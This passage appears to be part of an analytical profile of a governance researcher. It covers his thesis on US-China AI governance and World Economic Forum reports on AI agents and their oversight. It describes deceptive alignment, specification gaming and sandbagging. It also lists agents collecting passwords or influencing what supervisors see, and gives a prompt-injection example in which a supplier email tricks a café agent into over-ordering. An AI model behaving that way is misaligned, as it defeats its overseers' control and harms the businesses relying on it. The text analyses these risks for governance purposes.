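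Larsen's evidence on values comes mostly from official statements, in which the two countries can express similar values. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent helped to write, endorse privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy. The countries' approaches to governing AI also differ less than his summary suggests, since the United States has an industrial policy and Chinese companies have their own ethical codes. His evidence suggests that both governments steer AI, but that American companies are much freer to refuse to follow.

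### Rivalry and the case for shared rules

Larsen forecast that these differences could lead to two separate systems of AI governance, one based on free-market democracy and the other on state capitalism under a communist party, though he called this scenario "speculative at best". He expected early choices to limit later ones, because engineers build a society's values into its systems. He didn't expect the European Union to offer a middle way, since it shares the American objection to using AI for social control.

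Rivalry was already pushing the two governments apart. Both wanted digital sovereignty, meaning national control over domestic data and the supply of important hardware and software. The United States restricted exports to Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek by putting them on its "entity list". China created a list of "unreliable" foreign companies and planned to replace Windows on government computers with a Chinese operating system.

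Larsen argued that treating AI as a zero-sum race harms both countries. Governments in a hurry may neglect safeguards, and incompatible rules for data and software divide the internet into closed systems. American restrictions also give China a stronger reason to become self-sufficient, because they show that it can't rely on American suppliers. His experiment on data sharing suggests another harm, since reminders of the rivalry made Chinese internet users slightly more willing to give companies their data.

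A defender of export controls could accept all of this and still support them, because the controls may be worth the push towards self-sufficiency if they keep advanced chips from the Chinese military for several years. Larsen didn't estimate the length or value of any delay, so he identified a real drawback of the controls without showing that it outweighs the benefit.

He was more hopeful about agreement on technical practices. Audits could record how an algorithm makes decisions and reveal errors or discrimination, and governments with different politics could use similar methods. His other example, the regulation of recommendation algorithms, is less promising. Both countries could require audits of what an app recommends, but a Chinese auditor would also have to check that the app promotes approved content. He also supported new international forums on AI.

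#### Two meanings of alignment

In the thesis, "AI alignment" mostly refers to countries' rules. When Larsen describes companies' ethical principles, he also writes of "value alignment", in a sense close to how safety researchers use the term. Near the end, he connects international harmonisation with "AI alignment and the advent of AGI" but doesn't say which meaning he intends.

Common rules would not ensure that AI systems behave as intended, because two countries could adopt the same audits and both fail to detect a system pursuing the wrong goal. Two countries could also build systems that behave as intended while their laws remain incompatible. Common rules might still help with the technical problem by reducing the pressure to cut corners, which is probably the connection Larsen had in mind.

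### The forecast since 2022

After his thesis, Larsen wrote for Brookings about digital sovereignty and about European and American rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. His doctoral work had largely left out the European Union.

Guest and Wei's research on general-purpose AI supports Larsen's forecast of divergence. In *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, they found that the United States and China differ in the focus and main principles of their domestic regulation and in their approach to international governance. Like Larsen, they thought the two countries might still need to cooperate on safety.

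He also predicted that competition with China would make American policymakers less willing to regulate, and this has held up well at the federal level. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026), Ryan Hass noted that the Trump administration often cites the idea of a race as a reason to limit regulation of AI companies.

American states, by contrast, have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Self-regulation therefore no longer adequately describes the American system, though "fragmented" still does because the rules come from individual states.

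His expectation that the two countries' technology would separate has held up less well. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, many Chinese companies now release open-weight models, which developers can download and adapt. These releases go well beyond the frameworks and datasets of the national platforms, and they give foreign developers a reason to build on Chinese technology. They also serve Chinese industrial policy. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI cheaply, so that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other.

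This openness may not last. In *China's AI Has Winning Formula America Don't Panic*, Hsu cites reports that Chinese authorities have met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some of their most advanced models. He urges the United States to respond with more open models rather than a ban. If both governments chose restrictions instead, the separation Larsen feared would extend to the models.

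## Reports on AI safety and AI agents at the World Economic Forum

At the World Economic Forum, Larsen moved from academic research to writing guidance with companies. Most of this work was part of the AI Governance Alliance, which the Forum launched in June 2023 to advise on how to develop and govern AI, according to the Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024).

### How the Alliance produces a report

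On 16 November 2023 the Forum held an AI Governance Summit with more than 200 participants, one of whom described it in Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023). Some participants called for regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and for talking more about the benefits of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Larsen also wrote for Brookings, but this account is not his, since its author mentions having recently written a book on Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution.

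According to the World Economic Forum (2024), the summit helped lay the groundwork for the Alliance's first three briefing papers, one for each of its tracks. The Forum released all three in Davos on 18 January.

A working group usually writes its reports with a consulting company. Accenture was the "knowledge partner" of the regulation group, which had more than 110 members when it produced the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024). The safe systems group, which Larsen worked with, partnered first with IBM Consulting and then with Capgemini, a French technology and consulting company. Capgemini also supplied staff, and its *AI safe systems and technologies* describes two employees as Forum fellows working on AI agents.

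The reports on agents draw on meetings, workshops and interviews with working-group members. They don't give the number of interviews or record where members disagreed. Each has a disclaimer that the Forum "facilitated and endorsed" the process, but that the results do not necessarily represent its views or those of all its members and partners. A company named in the acknowledgements has therefore not promised to follow the advice, and the text is not evidence of Larsen's personal opinion, even when he is credited.

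### The papers of 2024

Larsen's part in the three relevant papers of 2024 is unconfirmed, although he signed articles on the subjects of two of them.

The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), written with IBM Consulting, divides responsibility for generative models among the people who create them, adapt them, use them directly or use applications built on them. Its main advice is to put safeguards in place as early as possible, which software engineers call "shifting left". For example, a model's creators can red-team it before release by attacking it with harmful prompts, so that companies building on it don't each have to find the same faults. The framework acknowledges that red teaming may miss unknown risks. It also describes a trade-off in releasing models openly, since outsiders can then inspect and improve them but their creators can no longer track misuse.

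The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) came from a separate expert group, the Global Future Council on the Future of AI, co-chaired by Virginia Dignum of Umeå University. The council wanted developers to document how they turn a value into a norm, build the norm into a system and check that the system follows it. In credit scoring, the value might be fairness and the check might be the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. If 40% of one group and 50% of another get loans, the ratio is 0.8. An auditor can verify the ratio but not whether it is fair enough. The council recognised this problem and said validating alignment requires agreement in society.

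Larsen and Dignum published the article *AI value alignment* (2024) under their own names. They used "alignment" as safety researchers do, rather than in the main sense used in Larsen's thesis.

The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024), written with Capgemini, was the first of three reports on AI agents. It distinguishes autonomy (the ability to operate and decide without constant human intervention) from authority (permission to take particular actions). Both later reports depend on this distinction.

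The same month, Larsen and Li described three ways an agent's goals can go wrong. It may exploit a loophole in its task (specification gaming), apply a learned goal wrongly in a new situation (goal misgeneralization), or appear aligned during tests while having other objectives (deceptive alignment). They recommended rigorous testing, continuous monitoring, and thresholds and alerts that reveal failures in real time. These measures suit the first two problems better than deceptive alignment, because an agent that behaves well whenever someone tests it will pass the tests, and an alert works only if someone has anticipated the behaviour that should trigger it.

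### How to classify an agent

Larsen's role is clearest in *AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance*, a white paper that the World Economic Forum published with Capgemini in November 2025. He is the only Forum employee among the main contributors, alongside five people from Capgemini. The paper also lists about 70 outside experts in its acknowledgements. Larsen probably led the Forum's side of the work, but the credits don't show who wrote which part.

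The white paper classifies agents along seven dimensions. Its simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A more demanding case is Mona, an agent that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a small café in Stockholm to see whether AI could run a business without human oversight. Audrey Duet, the Forum's head of data and AI innovation, described the experiment in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026). The Forum has not published a classification of Mona, so the last column applies the white paper's scheme to the facts Duet gives.

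| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Café manager |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Navigates a home and cleans floors | Sets prices, orders stock, deals with suppliers, hires staff |
| Role | Specialist | Generalist |
| Predictability | Deterministic: the same input gives the same output | Non-deterministic: a language model's answers vary |
| Autonomy | Medium | High |
| Authority | Low | High, since it can spend money and choose staff |
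| Use case | Household cleaning | Running a small café |
| Environment | Moderate | Complex, since customers, staff and suppliers all react to it |

The scheme's most useful feature is that it treats autonomy and authority as separate design choices. The café's owner could let the agent plan the whole menu but not pay for anything. This would limit the damage from a bad plan without making the agent worse at planning, and the owner can easily check who holds the payment password.

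The scheme's weakness is that it has no thresholds for low, medium and high. Even the vacuum cleaner's environment is "moderate" in the white paper and "relatively simple" in Larsen's article about it a month later. The difference hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but a company could justify weaker supervision of an agent by rating its autonomy as medium rather than high. Larsen's earlier classification of AI technologies had the same problem.

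### Evaluation and oversight

The working group recommends testing an agent's basic abilities first, then trying it in a sandbox (a copy of the working environment where mistakes do no harm), and then using it under close supervision. The group advises full deployment only if the agent proves reliable. Testers measure how often the agent completes a task, how long it takes, what errors it makes, how well it uses tools and how it handles unusual cases.

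Testers could give the café manager simulated suppliers and check whether its orders fit the menu, including on days when a delivery fails to arrive. This test would have been relevant to Mona, which ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed.

Larsen argued under his own name that general benchmarks provide only early signals, and that real assurance comes from tests resembling the conditions of use. Developers and the companies adopting an agent therefore need to work together, because developers know the system and adopters know the workplace. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* supports his view of benchmarks, concluding that many existing evaluation methods suit static models but work poorly for systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals.

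The test results feed into a risk assessment, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its impact. The simplest version multiplies the two. Suppose the café manager has a 5% chance each week of placing a useless order worth 10,000 kronor. The expected loss is 500 kronor a week, and a limit of 2,000 kronor per order would reduce it to 100. In the white paper's terms, the 500 kronor is the inherent risk and the 100 kronor left after safeguards is the residual risk. The paper doesn't give a general formula or an acceptable level of risk, and its contributors acknowledged that setting clear thresholds remains a central challenge.

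Every agent should have a unique identifier, a log of its actions and access only to what its task requires, and people should be able to take over critical work if the agent fails. Human supervision increases with risk. With a "human-in-the-loop", the agent prepares an action and a person must approve it. With a "human-on-the-loop", the agent acts within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene. The café's owner might approve each hiring decision but only monitor the agent when it sets the price of a cake.

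Requiring human approval for every action soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each, the work takes almost 17 hours. In the 2026 playbook, the World Economic Forum and Capgemini note that tired reviewers become less careful, that agents may act faster than anyone can check, and that people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation. They recommend saving human review for actions with serious consequences, rotating reviewers, and testing reviewers on cases where the right answer is known.

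Another option is to have agents monitor other agents. Larsen thought this could make large-scale oversight possible, but warned that depending on it creates new vulnerabilities. For example, two agents built on the same model may share a blind spot. The playbook is stricter on this than his article and rules out relying solely on AI-based oversight for any critical boundary.

### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

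The World Economic Forum published the playbook on 26 May 2026. Larsen is among its main contributors, with Duet, another Forum employee and the same five people from Capgemini. He had left his post by then, so it is unclear how much of the final text he worked on.

The playbook introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which records what an organisation has authorised an agent to do in a particular workflow. The same agent needs a separate profile for each workflow. The ACAP adds to existing documents such as model cards, which describe what a system is and can do. The playbook has no worked example, so the last column below uses the café manager again, with invented limits.

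| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the café manager |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and responsible owner | Runs stock and prices; may not sign leases; the café's owner is responsible |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and legal jurisdictions | One café in Sweden, with access to sales records and supplier email |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Actions that are allowed, conditional or forbidden, and who approves them | May order up to 2,000 kronor; needs approval above that and for hiring |
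| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing the limits | The payment system rejects larger orders without the owner's approval |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results required for release and for any increase in authority | Orders match the menu in 98% of simulated weeks |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Actions, failures, near-misses and changes | A record of every order, with an alert for unusual quantities |
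| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates and events that require a new approval | Review every three months and whenever the language model changes |

The organisation fills in the profile in three phases: design, deployment and monitoring. It can't move to the next phase until the required sections are complete and the responsible people have approved them. Before the agent goes live, staff must show that they can pause it, withdraw its access and shut it down safely. If the café manager performs well for several months, the owner can raise its spending limit, but only with new evidence and a new approval.

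Section D matters most for safety because it turns a written rule into a technical barrier. A supplier's email might contain hidden instructions telling the agent to buy 500 cases of milk, an attack called prompt injection. An instruction to ignore such messages may fail, but a payment system that rejects the order works even if the agent has been fooled. The agent's memory also needs limits. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* explains that a single memory for messages, documents and other tools makes an assistant more useful, but also concentrates the risk if someone compromises the assistant.

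Duet argues that the failures in Andon Labs' experiments were failures of governance, caused partly by unclear boundaries and insufficient oversight. This is only partly convincing, because permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but good decisions within those limits depend on its abilities and the tests it has passed. A spending limit would have reduced the cost of Mona's order, but the order would still have been unsuitable. Luna, a similar agent running a shop in San Francisco, struggled to match its prices to demand, and an agent can set a poor price without exceeding its authority.

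#### Several agents and deceptive behaviour

When one agent calls another, the second may use only the permissions that both hold. If the café manager may spend 2,000 kronor and a purchasing agent 5,000, the purchasing agent may spend only 2,000 on the manager's behalf. This prevents an agent from gaining authority by delegating a task. But according to the playbook, agents that follow the rules individually can still break them collectively. For example, two purchasing agents could each stay within their limit but together exhaust the café's budget.

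Dealings between organisations are harder still, because the café's agent and a supplier's agent might have different limits and approval rules. The playbook has no general method for resolving such conflicts.

The playbook also covers the deception problem that Larsen and Li raised in 2024. It lists warning signs, such as an agent collecting unusual amounts of data or passwords, trying to influence what its supervisors see, or deliberately underperforming in tests. It advises organisations that see these signs to contain the agent immediately and investigate. This is more specific than the 2024 advice, but detecting deliberate underperformance requires some independent evidence of what the agent can do, and the playbook doesn't explain how to get it.

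Cognizant's summary of its March 2026 interview with Larsen includes questions about how much autonomy an agent should have, what data and tools it may use, and how an organisation can trace the reasoning behind its decisions. The ACAP addresses all three. The summary doesn't quote Larsen, so it is better evidence of the topics he discussed than of his answers.

### How far the recommendations can be trusted

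An auditor can check whether much of the advice on agents has been followed, for example by confirming that an agent has a named owner and testing its stop button. Other recommendations, such as keeping supervision meaningful, depend on judgement. An ACAP can also be complete in all seven sections but still be poor, because its tests are easy and its limits generous.

The playbook lists faster deployment and lower operational and reputational risk among its intended outcomes, but it has no data comparing organisations that use the ACAP with others, so it does not show whether the scheme reduces harm. Its advice is based on practitioners' experience and established principles such as limiting access. This is reasonable for a new field, but it is much weaker evidence than Larsen had for the claims in his survey experiments.

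The partnership with Capgemini is another reason for caution, because the company sells help with adopting AI. The World Economic Forum supports its claim that oversight is falling behind with a figure from Capgemini's own research institute, which found that 82% of executives plan to adopt agents within one to three years. The reports are also written mainly for organisations that want to use agents. They describe employees largely as supervisors, or as people who are more likely to become "champions of adoption" if they are involved early. Neither report lists a trade union among its contributors.

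Despite the partnership, the playbook isn't simply promotional. It advises organisations to decide first whether they need an agent, and to use ordinary automation when they can specify every step in advance. It also recommends starting with tasks where errors are minor and reversible.

No independent assessment of the two *AI Agents in Action* reports has surfaced. Women in AI promoted the 2025 white paper, but the organization's head of partnerships had contributed to it. The design firm frog, which published *Rewriting the Playbook for Agentic AI*, also helped to produce the white paper, and two Cognizant executives are in the acknowledgements of both reports. Digital Watch's *The AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum unveiled the Presidio* is an outside summary of the earlier Presidio framework but doesn't evaluate it.

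The Forum's main advantage is that it can bring competitors together. Its *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* describes the working group's purpose as building consensus among chief scientists, technical leaders and developers. Employees of leading American and Chinese companies contributed to both reports, and a shared vocabulary for permissions would help if their agents had to deal with one another. In his thesis, Larsen had hoped for this kind of technical agreement. Governments were much less visible in the work on agents. The 2025 acknowledgements include one national official, from Ukraine's digital ministry, and the 2026 list has none.
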